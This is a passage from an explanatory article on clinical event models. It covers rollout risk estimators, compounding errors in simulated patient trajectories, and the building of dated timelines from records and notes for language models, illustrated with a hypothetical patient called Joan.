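REACH = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_T)

These divisions make every outcome-free rollout more likely than in ordinary sampling. Multiplying by (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_T) exactly reverses the change. The average of this product over many REACH rollouts is therefore the ordinary chance that the outcome never happens, and one minus that average is the risk. Survival analysis uses the same logic, with each token here carrying a small hazard.

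Suppose one of Joan's rollouts has three steps, in which the probability of a heart failure admission is 0.02, 0.05 and 0.01, and no admission occurs. Counting gives this rollout a 0. The other two methods give

SCOPE = 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.080

REACH = 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.078

To compare the methods over many rollouts, suppose these three probabilities are the same every time. Ordinary sampling then has four possible outcomes.

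| Admission | Chance | Counting | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| At step 1 | 2.0% | 1 | 0.02 |
| At step 2 | 4.9% | 1 | 0.07 |
| At step 3 | 0.9% | 1 | 0.08 |
| Never | 92.2% | 0 | 0.08 |
| Average, weighted by chance | | 0.078 | 0.078 |

SCOPE's estimate is slightly too high in rollouts where the admission never happens and lower in those where it comes early, so its average is also 0.078. REACH gives 0.078 in every rollout. With 100 rollouts, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points for counting, 0.09 for SCOPE and zero for REACH. In a real simulation, the probabilities depend on what else happens in the rollout, so REACH's estimates vary too.

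SCOPE can do worse than counting when an outcome is likely. Its sum can exceed 1, and capping it at 1 would make the average too low. In simulations with simple artificial sequences, SCOPE became less precise than counting once the true risk was above about 80%. Solo and colleagues proved that REACH is never less precise than SCOPE or counting with the same number of rollouts.

However, REACH needs extra rollouts. If an ordinary rollout contains the outcome, the program has to go back to the point just before it and simulate a different ending. This adds little computation when the outcome is rare, but it has to be done separately for each outcome, whereas SCOPE can use a single set of rollouts for any number of outcomes.

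### Savings in MIMIC-IV and Chicago

Solo and colleagues trained a model with about a billion parameters on each of two datasets, MIMIC-IV and records from the University of Chicago's hospital. The models received the first 24 hours of each hospital stay and simulated the rest. The researchers measured how many tokens each method had to generate to stay within 0.01 of the AUROC from counting 100 rollouts. A value of 4 in the table means the new method needed a quarter as many tokens as counting.

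| Outcome | MIMIC-IV, SCOPE / REACH | Chicago, SCOPE / REACH |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care admission | 1.0 / 0.95 | 1.3 / 1.4 |
| Mechanical ventilation | 0.9 / 1.3 | 0.8 / 1.1 |
| Death in hospital | 5.5 / 5.1 | 3.7 / 3.5 |
| Very low potassium | 85 / 83 | 75 / 73 |
| Very high sodium | 85 / 83 | 10 / 9.5 |
| Median of all outcomes tested | 2.5 / 2.7 | 3.2 / 3.4 |

For very low potassium in MIMIC-IV, one rollout scored with SCOPE did about as well as 85 counted rollouts. Ratios this large partly reflect how badly counting handles rare events, since even 100 counted rollouts had not reached the best possible AUROC. The ratios are also uncertain. For very high sodium, the 95% interval is 12 to 100 in MIMIC-IV and 0.8 to 80 in Chicago. The median ratios are a better guide to what a hospital could expect for a typical outcome.

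The rerun of ARES gave a similar pattern. For deaths in hospital, 11 rollouts with SCOPE or 10 with REACH matched the AUROC of 0.925 from 100 counted rollouts. For intensive care admission, matching 100 counted rollouts took 89 with SCOPE or 82 with REACH. The paper's explanation is that doctors decide on intensive care after other events that already appear in the rollout. Once a rollout contains a breathing tube, for example, admission is nearly certain, so there is little uncertainty left for the new methods to average out. Death in hospital is rarer, and the preceding tokens predict it less well.

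Both methods also require the outcome to be a single token. This works for a death or the start of a hospital stay, but Curiosity splits many diagnosis codes into two or three tokens, and some of its tasks count a diagnosis only if it comes during an emergency visit or hospital stay. To use SCOPE or REACH for such outcomes, developers would have to add a special token to the training data wherever a patient's record meets the full definition.

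### Precise estimates of the wrong risk

Solo and colleagues prove that SCOPE and REACH are unbiased, meaning that their estimates average to the risk implied by the model's probabilities. That risk can still be wrong for the patient. Suppose that 15% of patients like Joan return to hospital with heart failure within a year, but the model's probabilities imply 8%. With enough rollouts, counting, SCOPE and REACH would all converge to 8%. The confidence intervals in ARES would not reveal the error, because they cover only the randomness of the draws. With 10,000 rollouts, the interval would be about 7.5% to 8.5%, far from the true rate of 15%.

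Curiosity's results for hyperlipidaemia suggest that this is a real problem. About 11% of these patients had a stroke within three years and 14% had cardiovascular disease within one year, so counting 80 rollouts should have added fairly similar noise to both predictions. Yet Curiosity was 0.042 behind the task-specific model for stroke and only 0.007 behind for cardiovascular disease. Accuracy on the hyperlipidaemia tasks also improved little beyond about 64 rollouts. Most of the stroke gap therefore probably comes from the model's probabilities or the longer simulation, which a better estimator would not fix.

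The only way to find such errors is to compare predicted risks with what happened to real patients. Waxler and colleagues did this for the number of visits in the following year. On average, Curiosity's predicted probability of no hospital admission differed from the actual rate by 1.7 percentage points, and its predicted probability of no office visit differed by 4.3 points. But they included only patients who had another visit more than a year after the simulation began. This excluded everyone who died during the year, so the test provides little evidence about calibration for the sickest patients.

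## How errors grow as a simulated future gets longer

During training, an event model predicts each entry in a patient's record from the real entries before it, even if it predicted those entries poorly. Researchers call this teacher forcing. In a rollout, the model adds each event it generates to the history and predicts the next event from that, so an early mistake can affect everything after it.

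Suppose 3% of patients like Joan receive a diagnosis of severe kidney disease within a year, but the model's probabilities imply 10%. About ten of 100 rollouts will then contain the diagnosis, seven more than there should be. In those rollouts, the model goes on to generate what usually follows severe kidney disease, so metformin stops, blood tests become frequent, drugs for anaemia appear, and another heart failure admission becomes more likely. The overestimate therefore also distorts the model's predictions of Joan's drugs, tests and admissions.

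A rollout can also reach a history unlike any in the training data. For example, the model might generate the severe diagnosis and then an eGFR of 54, which is far too high for severe disease. The model has had little training in predicting what follows such a combination.

A simple calculation shows how much the spread of errors could matter. Suppose that a model makes a serious mistake at 1% of steps. If each mistake affected only its own step, a rollout of 100 steps would contain one wrong step on average. If every step after the first mistake were wrong too, the average would be

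Σ (1 − 0.99ᵗ) ≈ 37, for t from 1 to 100

Real models probably fall somewhere in between, since many mistakes are harmless and later events can override them.

### Errors and ordinary uncertainty

Even a perfect model's predictions get worse further into the future. Suppose a blood value moves up or down at random by about one unit a day. A perfect model would be off by about one unit tomorrow and three units in nine days, because the typical total of independent changes grows with the square root of time. Falling accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model's errors are compounding.

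Calibration is better than ranking at separating model error from the inherent difficulty of predicting further ahead. As the horizon grows, a perfect model's predictions move towards the average rate, so it ranks patients less well but stays calibrated. If calibration gets worse with a longer horizon, something in the model is wrong.

Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models*, measured calibration in this way. A world model simulates how a state changes over time, often in response to actions. In their model, the actions are drugs. The model divides a hospital stay into six-hour windows, encodes the vital signs and laboratory results in each window as 128 numbers, and predicts the next window's numbers from the last two windows and the drugs given. A separate classifier then estimates a risk,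 such as that of sepsis, from each simulated state.

They sorted the predicted risks into bands and calculated the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (share of patients in band) × |actual rate − average predicted risk|

If half the patients have an average predicted risk of 10% and an actual rate of 12%, and the other half have 30% and 24%, the error is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6, or 4 percentage points.

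The error was lowest when the researchers re-anchored the model, giving it the patient's real measurements again and predicting only one step ahead. When the model continued from its own predictions for up to ten windows (60 hours), the error generally grew with the number of steps, although predicted and actual rates stayed broadly in line. The growth might have been larger if the researchers had not already adjusted the predictions to fit outcomes in a validation set.

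Ranking declined much less. For sepsis in MIMIC-IV, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.307 from simulated states and 0.321 from real ones. For long hospital stays, it was higher from simulated states, at 0.538 against 0.500. A simulated state can be more informative because it carries information from the starting windows and from the drugs given since, while the encoding of a real state covers only one six-hour window.

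### EHRWorld's retention rate

Mu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EHRWorld*, fine-tuned general language models on about 110,000 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV to predict test results. They measured the growth of errors with a retention rate:

retention = score over the full trajectory ÷ score for the next step

For the next-step score, the model receives the patient's real results so far. For the full-trajectory score, it receives its own earlier predictions, starting from admission. The table compares the largest EHRWorld model with GPT-5.2, which had no special training for the task. Each cell gives the next-step score, the full-trajectory score and the retention.

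| Score | EHRWorld | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric results within 25% of the true value | 0.806 / 0.716 / 88.8% | 0.789 / 0.674 / 85.4% |
| Results correctly normal or abnormal (F1) | 0.784 / 0.667 / 85.1% | 0.741 / 0.627 / 84.6% |
| Results in words, such as bacterial cultures (F1) | 0.928 / 0.913 / 98.4% | 0.620 / 0.553 / 89.2% |
| Average | 0.839 / 0.765 / 91.2% | 0.717 / 0.618 / 86.2% |

Mu and colleagues report an average retention of 92.6% for EHRWorld and a retention of 86.2% for GPT-5.2 on results in words, but their own scores give the 91.2% and 89.2% shown here. Most of EHRWorld's advantage in retention comes from results in words. The two models lose almost the same share of their accuracy when predicting whether a result is normal or abnormal.

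The retention rate also combines the effects of compounding errors and ordinary uncertainty. Potassium is easier to predict when the last measured value is from yesterday than when it is from admission, so even a perfect model would have a retention rate below 100%.

However, the test is easier than a free simulation. At every step, EHRWorld receives the tests and drugs that real doctors ordered, and diagnoses from the discharge summary. A wrongly predicted kidney result therefore can't lead to the wrong drugs. Mu and colleagues also removed stays in the top tenth for length or for the number of certain events, where errors would have had the most steps to build up. They acknowledge that errors still carry forward in long rollouts.

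Over short horizons, the added error can be negligible. *ECG-WM* (2026), which simulates heart tracings, compared predictions from simulated earlier states with predictions from the true ones and found 100.3% retention. The paper cautions that this does not guarantee stability over much longer horizons.

### Why a flat error curve can mislead

A model can keep its error almost constant by predicting something close to the average patient every time. *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models* (2026) tested several methods over eight steps and found this problem in one of them. That method's error grew slowly, but the spread of its predictions shrank to 0.415, where 1 would match real patients. The error of the paper's own model, PhysioWorld, rose from 8.52 to 10.28, but the model kept nearly all of its advantage over predicting no change. Its skill score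 was 0.258 at the first step and 0.247 at the eighth.

*Clin-JEPA* (Yang, Arora and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to separate the two effects. Its encoder, a language model, reads each hour of an intensive-care record as text and turns it into 4,096 numbers. A second network, the predictor, then predicts how these numbers change from hour to hour, using the treatments the patient actually received. Unlike EHRWorld, *Clin-JEPA* leaves out the diagnosis codes assigned at discharge, because they would reveal how the stay ended.

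After 24 hours of real data, the predictor simulated the next 48. Yang and colleagues split the growth in its error into two factors:

error(48 h) ÷ error(1 h) = [R(48 h) ÷ R(1 h)] × [M(48 h) ÷ M(1 h)]

M is how far the real patient's encoded state has moved since the simulation began. R is the predictor's error divided by M, so it measures the error relative to assuming no change. The error equals R times M, so its growth from 1 hour to 48 hours is the product of two factors. The first is the growth in R, which is the predictor's loss of skill, and the second is the growth in M, which is how much further the real state moves in 48 hours than in one.

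| Training method | Growth in error | Loss of skill | Movement of the real state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and predictor trained together | 2.21 | 1.06 | 2.09 |
| Encoder trained first by filling in hidden parts of the record | 1.52 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Encoder trained first on clinical text only | 1.39 | 1.36 | 1.02 |

The jointly trained system's error grows the most, but the system loses the least skill. Its error grows because its encoder places a patient about twice as far from the starting point after 48 hours as after one hour. The text-only encoder barely separates the patient's states at those two times, so the predictor's target hardly moves and its error curve looks flat.

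A loss of skill of 1.06 means the predictor's relative error was only 6% higher at 48 hours than at one hour. It doesn't show how accurate the predictor was at either time.

### The intensive-care simulator

*Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator for planning beds and staff. Its model, trained on MIMIC-IV, covers 64 measurements and 25 types of event. It can predict a patient's state at any requested time, which lets many simulated patients share one clock and compete for the same beds. For each of 670 held-out patients, the researchers generated 16 futures of up to 14 days, starting at admission to intensive care.

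| Over 14 days | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Mean stay | 2.92 days | 2.80 days |
| Median stay | 1.92 days | 1.74 days |
| Patients who left intensive care alive | 92.1% | 89.9% |
| Patients who died in intensive care | 5.3% | 7.6% |
| Patients with a start of respiratory support | 44.2% | 29.7% |
| Patients with a start of circulatory support | 42.7% | 27.3% |
| Share of patient-hours on both kinds of support | 0.63% | 1.16% |
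| Mean length of respiratory episodes with a recorded end | 20.6 hours | 38.7 hours |
| Respiratory episodes with no recorded end | 40.0% | 10.6% |

The mean simulated stay is only about three hours too long. But the model starts respiratory support in about 50% too many patients, and the episodes it ends are barely half as long as real ones. It also simulates about 30% too few deaths.

Errors for individual patients can cancel, leaving the total correct. Suppose that three of ten patients need a ventilator for 40 hours each. A simulation that puts six patients on ventilators for 20 hours each gives the same total of 120 hours, but at least three of the six didn't need ventilation, and any who did came off too early. Errors in length of stay also cancel if the simulation discharges one patient after one day instead of five and another after five days instead of one.

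Accurate totals are weak evidence that a model predicts individual patients well. Li and colleagues also fitted a Markov model, which uses only the patient's current level of support and the time since admission. Its average error in the share of patients in each state was 1.53%, against 1.58% for the neural network, so a model with almost no information about the individual can predict occupancy just as well.

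The neural network captures some differences between patients that the Markov model cannot. The researchers matched 404 pairs of patients who had just moved to the same single kind of support, one from no support and the other from two kinds. Those who had come from no support were less likely to come off support within 24 hours, by 6.7 percentage points in reality and 6.4 in the simulation. The Markov model gave both groups the same forecast. This is good evidence that the network uses the patient's history, though the comparison covers only one day and the interval for the real difference runs from 0.3 to 12.9 points.

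It is unclear how much of the 14-day error comes from compounding, because the model might overestimate the rate of respiratory support from the start. However, when Li and colleagues used the model to predict the risk of death, admission or readmission directly from real histories, the recalibrated predictions were close to the actual rates. They note that good performance on these predictions did not prevent wrong event rates in the rollouts.

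Whether these errors matter depends on the use. One test compared handling urgent tasks first with handling tasks in order of arrival. With few staff, the urgent-first rule cut the total wait for urgent tasks by 15.8 hours per patient in simulated histories and by 15.0 hours in real ones. A hospital could reasonably use the simulator to compare such rules, but not to predict which patient will need a ventilator.

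Checking that individual futures look realistic doesn't solve this problem. Pellegrini and colleagues found few impossible values or implausible jumps in EHR2Path's simulations, and accuracy declined only gradually over 24 hours. But a realistic course can still be wrong for the patient being simulated. Fan and colleagues warn that more realistic generation makes it easier to produce futures that look plausible but are clinically wrong, and they call for calibrated uncertainty over whole trajectories.

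### Recalibration and re-anchoring

Recalibration adjusts a trained model's outputs to better match real outcomes. Li and colleagues used data from validation patients to fit corrections such as multipliers for event rates. For direct predictions 72 hours ahead, the model's 80% intervals contained the real value 65.5% of the time before recalibration and 81.4% of the time afterwards.

Recalibration improved the rollouts less. All the simulated figures in the table above come from the recalibrated model. Li and colleagues also measured the distance between the simulated and real mix of events, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Even after recalibration, this distance grew by 0.038 each time the maximum number of events doubled, which adds about 0.30 over the eight doublings from one event to 256. A multiplier can lower the overall rate of respiratory support, but it can't identify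 the patients who should not have received it.

Re-anchoring brings the simulation back to the patient's real record whenever new data arrive. ARES does this by starting new rollouts as entries appear. EHRWorld's two scores give a rough idea of the benefit. In the next-step test, which re-anchors the model at every step, 80.6% of numeric results were within 25% of the true value, compared with 71.6% without this re-anchoring. Some of that gain comes from having newer information, and the rest from removing the model's own mistakes.

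Re-anchoring helps little with long forecasts. If Joan's doctor wants a five-year forecast today, there are no future measurements to re-anchor to. A simulation would also have gone uncorrected throughout the 26-month gap in her record. If a new entry in the real record is wrong, re-anchoring brings that error into the simulation.

### Asking for the outcome directly

A model that predicts the outcome at the chosen horizon in one step doesn't need to feed its own output back in. Chandak, Kondas and colleagues (2026), in *EveryQuery*, trained a model that takes a patient's history and a question, such as whether the patient will be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. The training questions could cover up to five years.

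Compared with an event model that simulated 20 futures per patient, EveryQuery had an average AUROC 14.3% higher on MIMIC-IV and 12.7% higher at a large academic medical centre, with no significant difference on a smaller third dataset. It needed 582 times less computation to make predictions. These gains don't measure the harm from compounding errors. Counting outcomes in only 20 rollouts is imprecise, so much of the improvement may come from removing random noise. EveryQuery also had more training targets, because it learned from an answer for every code at once.

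Lee and colleagues found the opposite in their system. Predicting intensive-care admission directly from two six-hour windows gave an AUROC of 0.793, or 0.801 with drug information. Predicting it from states simulated from the same two windows gave 0.891. The simulation uses the drugs recorded at each later step, which may explain part of the improvement, so the result doesn't show that simulation is better when future treatment is unknown.

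Direct answers can also contradict each other. Nothing in EveryQuery's formula prevents it from giving Joan a lower risk of admission within a year than within six months. It can estimate some combinations of outcomes by answering questions that assume an earlier event, but it does not produce a full sequence of events that a hospital could use to plan beds and staff.

### Training a model on its own output

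Changing how a model is trained can also reduce the mismatch between training and simulation. Lee and colleagues began with real states only, then increasingly replaced them with the model's own predictions while lengthening the rollout from one window to eight. When they removed either the real states or the gradual lengthening, training collapsed or the rollouts became unstable. A model apparently has to become fairly accurate over one step before it can learn from its own predictions.

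Yang and colleagues' results also support this approach. Shortly before the last phase of joint training, their predictor lost skill by a factor of 462 over 48 hours. In the last phase, they held the encoder fixed and trained the predictor on its own output over two steps, and the factor fell to 1.06. Training the predictor on its own output therefore seems essential. Joint training probably helps too, since a new predictor trained separately on the same finished encoder lost skill by a factor of 2.70, but the two training schedules differed in other ways.

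Adding the simulations to the first 24 hours of real data raised the average AUROC by 0.007 to 0.021 across three groups of tasks. For stays longer than seven days, AUROC rose from 0.849 to 0.921. But the simulation received the treatments recorded after the first 24 hours, and a treatment recorded on the third day shows that the patient is still in intensive care.

Even a stable predictor of this kind gives only one expected path. If a patient is equally likely to recover or get much worse, the average of the two outcomes can be a moderately ill state that occurs in neither future. Yang and colleagues plan to represent the uncertainty of a trajectory in later work, but for now their system cannot estimate risk by counting outcomes across different simulated futures, the way ETHOS and Curiosity do.

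## Turning codes and notes into a dated timeline for a general language model

Before a general language model can read a coded record, a program has to write the codes out as words. Events that appear only in notes also need dates, but the notes often give approximate dates or none.

### Writing codes out as words

The simplest method replaces each code with its official description and writes the gaps between events as text. Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026), in *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, do this in a system called tEHR. It rounds numbers to one decimal place and gives each gap in a convenient unit, from minutes to years. Joan's coded record would read roughly as follows:

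> Haemoglobin A1c 7.9. 2 weeks. Type 2 diabetes without complications. Metformin. 6 months. Haemoglobin A1c 6.8. 2 years. Estimated GFR 54. 1 year. Heart failure. 2 years. Haemoglobin A1c 8.4.

The program here writes the gaps as whole numbers, so they add up to about five and a half years, although the record covers six. The text also takes up more of the context window, since one description can need several tokens. For dense intensive-care data, *Can we generate portable representations for clinical time series data using LLMs?* (2026) found that writing the data out directly made the input too long and the results fragile at other hospitals, so its method summarises the data first.

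Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2025) use a more selective format in *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders*. Their program writes a structured document with headings for the patient's demographics, recent measurements and past visits, and cuts it off at 8,192 tokens. A general language model turns the document into one list of numbers, and a small classifier uses that list to predict an outcome. The language model needs no training on patient records.

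On 15 tasks from EHRSHOT, this method performed about as well as CLMBR. This is surprisingly good because CLMBR and EHRSHOT both come from Stanford, so the dataset suits CLMBR's vocabulary. The team also tested both methods on UK Biobank, where CLMBR has no token for many of the codes. *LLM Embeddings Match EHR Foundation Models*, a trade summary of the 2026 journal version, describes the gains there as modest and says the method needs far more computation than specialised models.

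### How much the words help

Guo and colleagues tried the same approach at SickKids with a newer language model. It reached an average AUROC of 0.863, against 0.884 for their event model PORTER, which did better on 69 of 74 tasks. Some of this gap may come from the document, which listed only the latest values of selected measurements. Each task needs its own instruction at the top of the document, so the language model has to process every record again for each task. Over all 74 tasks, this took 329 times as much computation as PORTER.

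Gupta and colleagues trained the language model itself, first on the written-out histories of about 290,000 MIMIC-IV patients and then on each task. The table compares the AUROC of their best model, based on Mistral-7B, with that of three alternatives. One alternative uses the same Mistral network but gives it a new token for each code instead of the words.

| Outcome | Gradient boosting on code counts | Transformer for codes | Mistral with code tokens | Mistral with text |
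|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.817 | 0.866 | 0.772 | 0.887 |
| Return to intensive care | 0.713 | 0.773 | 0.703 | 0.794 |
| Death in hospital | 0.868 | 0.911 | 0.871 | 0.932 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.742 | 0.765 | 0.766 | 0.775 |

Training was essential, since Mistral scored only 0.528 to 0.627 when the researchers gave it the text and asked for a prediction without training it. Gupta and colleagues also cite the large drop in performance when codes replaced words in the same network, but that comparison probably overstates the value of the words. With code tokens, Mistral did worse than simple counts on two of the four tasks, so it apparently never learned the new tokens well. Text raised AUROC by 0.010 to 0.021 over a transformer designed for codes.

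PORTER turns each event's description into numbers. To test how much the wording matters, Guo and colleagues replaced those numbers with random ones, so the model could recognise a description but learn nothing from its meaning. On familiar descriptions, average AUROC fell only from 0.884 to 0.879. When they renamed the events using the hospital's own terms, which the model had not been trained on, the version with meaningful numbers scored 0.848 and the version with random numbers scored 0.780. A model trained on enough records can learn what a code means from context, so the wording helps mainly when the codes change.

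Removing the written time gaps from tEHR made little difference, which Gupta and colleagues attributed to the order of events. But as in the SickKids experiment, most of the outcomes were near-term, with three of the four occurring during a hospital stay or within 30 days of it. The team also predicted pancreatic cancer from British primary-care records, where long gaps might matter more, but did not report results for that test with the gaps removed.

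### What notes add and why their dates are hard

Much of what happens to a patient never gets a code. Kumar, Noroozizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Text Knows What, Tables Know When*, used a language model to extract 8,439 events from discharge summaries, the reports that doctors write at the end of a hospital stay. They looked for each event in the coded data from the same stay. About a third (33.5%) had an adequate match at roughly the right time, and 35.1% had no match. The missing events included symptoms, such as chest pain that began a day earlier, and statements that a symptom was absent. Another 17.3% had a match at a different time, though some of these may be mistakes by the language model.

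In *From annotation to adaptation*, Andrew, Potier and colleagues (2026) wrote a guide for labelling the many ways French hospital reports express time. A date can be absolute ("24 May 2004"), relative ("two days after the operation"), approximate ("about ten days ago") or incomplete ("in August", with no year). The guide separates past visits from current and future ones, because a planned operation may never take place. It also has a label for conditions that began before a given date and continued through it, such as Joan's diabetes at every visit after 2019.

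Finding dates is easier than connecting them to the right events. On 490 reports, the F1 score for recognising dates was 0.96, while the best method reached 0.82 to 0.87 for the main types of relation between a symptom or disease and a time.

### Joan's note, step by step

The full paragraph about Joan's heart attack, from the clinic note of 22 November 2021, could read:

> Type 2 diabetes. Mild heart attack a couple of years ago, treated at another hospital. Stent fitted two days later, cardiac rehabilitation started six weeks after that. No chest pain since. Plan: repeat kidney test in two weeks.

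A program can turn this into a timeline in five steps.

1. **Find the events.** There are six: diabetes, the heart attack, the stent, rehabilitation, chest pain and the kidney test. The program has to mark the chest pain as absent and the kidney test as planned, or the timeline will contain a symptom Joan didn't have and a test she may never have had.
2. **Find the time expressions.** These are "a couple of years ago", "two days later", "six weeks after that", "since" and "in two weeks".
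3. **Relate them.** The stent came two days after the heart attack. Rehabilitation started six weeks after "that", which probably means the stent but could mean the heart attack. "Since" covers the whole period from the heart attack to the note.
4. **Anchor them to dates.** "A couple of years ago" and "in two weeks" both count from the day of the note. This puts the heart attack around November 2019 and the kidney test on 6 December 2021. The stent and rehabilitation then get their dates from the heart attack.
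5. **Resolve conflicts.** The coded record has a kidney result on 6 December 2021, so the planned test did take place. The note gives no date for the diabetes, but the table has a diagnosis on 18 March 2019. No coded entry can confirm the heart attack.

### From pairs of events to a full order

Earlier research concentrated on the first three steps. The 2012 i2b2 challenge provided discharge summaries annotated with events, time expressions and relations such as "before" and "overlap". A second annotated collection, THYME, was the basis of the Clinical TempEval series of contests. The best systems in these contests were at first statistical classifiers, and later ones used recurrent neural networks, which read text word by word.

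Most of these systems classified one pair of events at a time. A summary with 300 events has 44,850 pairs. Separate decisions can contradict each other, for example by putting A before B, B before C and C before A. Even a consistent set of relations gives only the order of events, not their dates.

In *CRAFT* (He, Arif and colleagues, 2026), a language model receives a report and a list of symptoms, and sorts all the symptoms at once into stages from earliest to latest. A second prompt, the verifier, scores the draft out of five and explains what to fix. The model produces up to four drafts. The paper tests this method on 3,166 reports of symptoms after COVID-19 vaccination. The table shows the percentage of reports in which every symptom was in the right stage.

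| Model | No verifier | With verifier, first draft | With verifier, up to four drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 26.3 | 26.9 | 35.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 36.6 | 37.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.7 | 27.5 | 28.0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 14.4 | 20.7 | 20.9 |

Feedback clearly helped only GPT-4.1. In one report, its first draft put shingles and memory loss in the same stage, the verifier flagged the error, and the second draft separated them correctly. Llama and MedGemma made nearly all of their gain in the first draft, before any feedback, so the gain probably comes from a small program that repairs the format of the answer before scoring. Claude did slightly worse with the verifier, which He and colleagues attribute to the verifier rejecting drafts that were already nearly right. Claude's first draft with a different prompt had the best overall score in the study, 40.4%, but revision lowered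 it to 35.7%.

These scores are low partly because one misplaced symptom makes the whole answer wrong. The four models are also at least a year old, so current ones would probably do better. But the researchers excluded reports in which the order was too ambiguous to label, and that kind of ambiguity is common in clinical notes.

### How one wrong anchor moves everything after it

A relative date is the sum of an anchor and an offset:

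date of event = anchor date + offset

If the anchor is wrong by 300 days, every event that depends on it is also wrong by 300 days. Suppose the other hospital sends a letter dating Joan's heart attack to 3 February 2019. The table compares the letter's date with two automatic timelines, one counting back from the 2021 note and the other from the copy pasted into the note of 11 March 2025.

| Event | From the 2021 note | From the 2025 copy | From the letter |
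|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 22 November 2019 | 11 March 2023 | 3 February 2019 |
| Stent | 24 November 2019 | 13 March 2023 | 5 February 2019 |
| Rehabilitation starts | 5 January 2020 | 24 April 2023 | 19 March 2019 |

The first timeline is off by 292 days and wrongly puts the heart attack after the diabetes diagnosis. The second is off by more than four years. It puts the heart attack three days before Joan's admission for heart failure, so a doctor could easily conclude that the heart attack caused the heart failure.

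In all three columns, the stent comes two days after the heart attack, and rehabilitation comes six weeks after the stent. A test that checks only the order of these events or the gaps between them would miss the error, which shows up only when the events are compared with the calendar or with other events that have their own dates.

Kumar and colleagues try to correct such errors with the coded data. Their system first picks a few anchor events, such as admission, surgery and discharge, and estimates the time between them. For each anchor, it retrieves the five most similar entries in the coded data and changes the time only if an entry clearly describes the same event. It then places the remaining events relative to the anchors, assembles the timeline and repeats the comparison for every event.

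They illustrate this with an invented stroke patient. From the text alone, the system dates a drug that reverses blood thinning to 1.5 hours after admission, but the medication record shows that the nurse gave it at 6.5 hours. The note puts a repeat brain scan after the drug, and the corrected timeline has it at 8.5 hours. With the drug at 1.5 hours, the scan could also have been placed several hours too early.

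Coded data brought a small measured benefit. The researchers tested six language models on 40 discharge summaries, for which medical experts had written reference timelines. They scored each model on the order of events and on how close its times were to the reference. Coded data improved seven of the 12 scores on average and made none worse. The only statistically clear improvement was in the accuracy of DeepSeek V3.2's times, which rose from 0.71 to 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect. DeepSeek also found the most events, but only 49% of those in the reference, and the time scores exclude the events it missed.

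Setting the anchors first seems to matter more than the coded data. DeepSeek put 69% of event pairs in the right order when it checked only the finished timeline, and 77% when it also checked the anchors. The text-only pipelines scored 68% and 74%, so most of the gain did not depend on the coded data.

Kumar and colleagues also warn that coded times can be misleading because a record mixes several kinds of date. Aligning notes with tables helps least with old, outside history such as Joan's heart attack, which has no coded entry to retrieve.

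### Keeping dates vague when the evidence is vague

Kumar and colleagues' system gives every event a single time, even when the note only hints at one. "22 November 2019" looks like a fact, although all Joan's doctor wrote was "a couple of years ago". Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues (2026), in *CliniCIRCA*, keep this uncertainty by giving each event one of four tags:

- **Exact:** the text states the date.
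- **Approximate:** the system worked out the date from an anchor.
- **Pre-admission:** the event belongs to the patient's earlier history.
- **Indeterminate:** the text gives no way to tell.

An approximate date is only as precise as the text allows. For Joan's heart attack, the approximate date would probably be "2019", which agrees with the letter. The exact-looking date is nearly ten months off.

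Zhang and colleagues ran their system with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 52 discharge summaries of patients with a psychiatric diagnosis. It produced 15,891 tagged events, and reviewers, including two psychiatric clinicians, corrected 629 errors, a rate of 4%, or about 12 per summary. This rate makes the system look more reliable than it is, because it extracted roughly one event for every six words, and many of these are easy to date. The paper points out that an invented event or a wrong date is much more dangerous for self-harm or a change of medication than for a routine test.

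Automatic checking was not reliable enough to replace the reviewers. When a newer Gemini model checked prose summaries written from the corrected timelines, it reported 262 errors, and the reviewers confirmed 39 of them.

The team also used 750 of the system's timelines to train smaller models that a hospital could run itself. Training raised Gemma 4 31B's score for finding events from 0.64 to 0.83, but lowered its score for tagging and dating them from 0.80 to 0.75, even though the researchers supplied the correct events. Four other models improved at dating, but none reached Gemma's original score. Dating events seems harder to teach by example than finding them.

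Zhang and colleagues' system processes one summary at a time, so it cannot detect conflicts between notes about the same heart attack. *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (Andrew, 2026) proposes an evidence graph for histories spread over many notes, which links each fact to the passages that support it. If a later note revises the fact, the graph keeps the old version and links it to the new one. When the system cannot answer, the graph stores the refusal and the reason for it. For Joan, the graph could show that "2019" came from the 2021 note and that the letter later replaced it with an exact date.

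Andrew tested this on 1,000 artificial patients. Two methods of compressing the graph removed about a third of it without changing the answer to any of the 6,813 test questions about which fact was current on a given day. This shows that the graph can preserve a history, but this part of the test used the correct facts, so it doesn't show whether a model can extract them.

The extraction test was less encouraging. Mistral Small 3.2, a language model, had to decide whether a diagnosis came before, after or at the same time as a treatment, and to decline if the note didn't say. It answered for 75.6% of one set of notes. After Andrew removed the timing information from those notes without marking the removal, it still answered for 27.7%. When an otherwise unchanged note ended with a sentence stating that the timing was missing, the model never answered. It seems to have relied heavily on explicit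 statements that evidence was missing, which real notes rarely include.

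## Testing whether general language models reason correctly across a patient's history

A correct timeline is only useful if the model can answer questions about it. Researchers test this ability with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. In benchmarks for long patient records, "temporal reasoning" covers several skills, and a model can be good at one and poor at another.

### Six skills

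The table gives one question of each kind about Joan, assuming that her record now includes the other hospital's letter about the heart attack.

| Skill | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a dated fact | What was Joan's HbA1c on 10 September 2019? | 6.8% |
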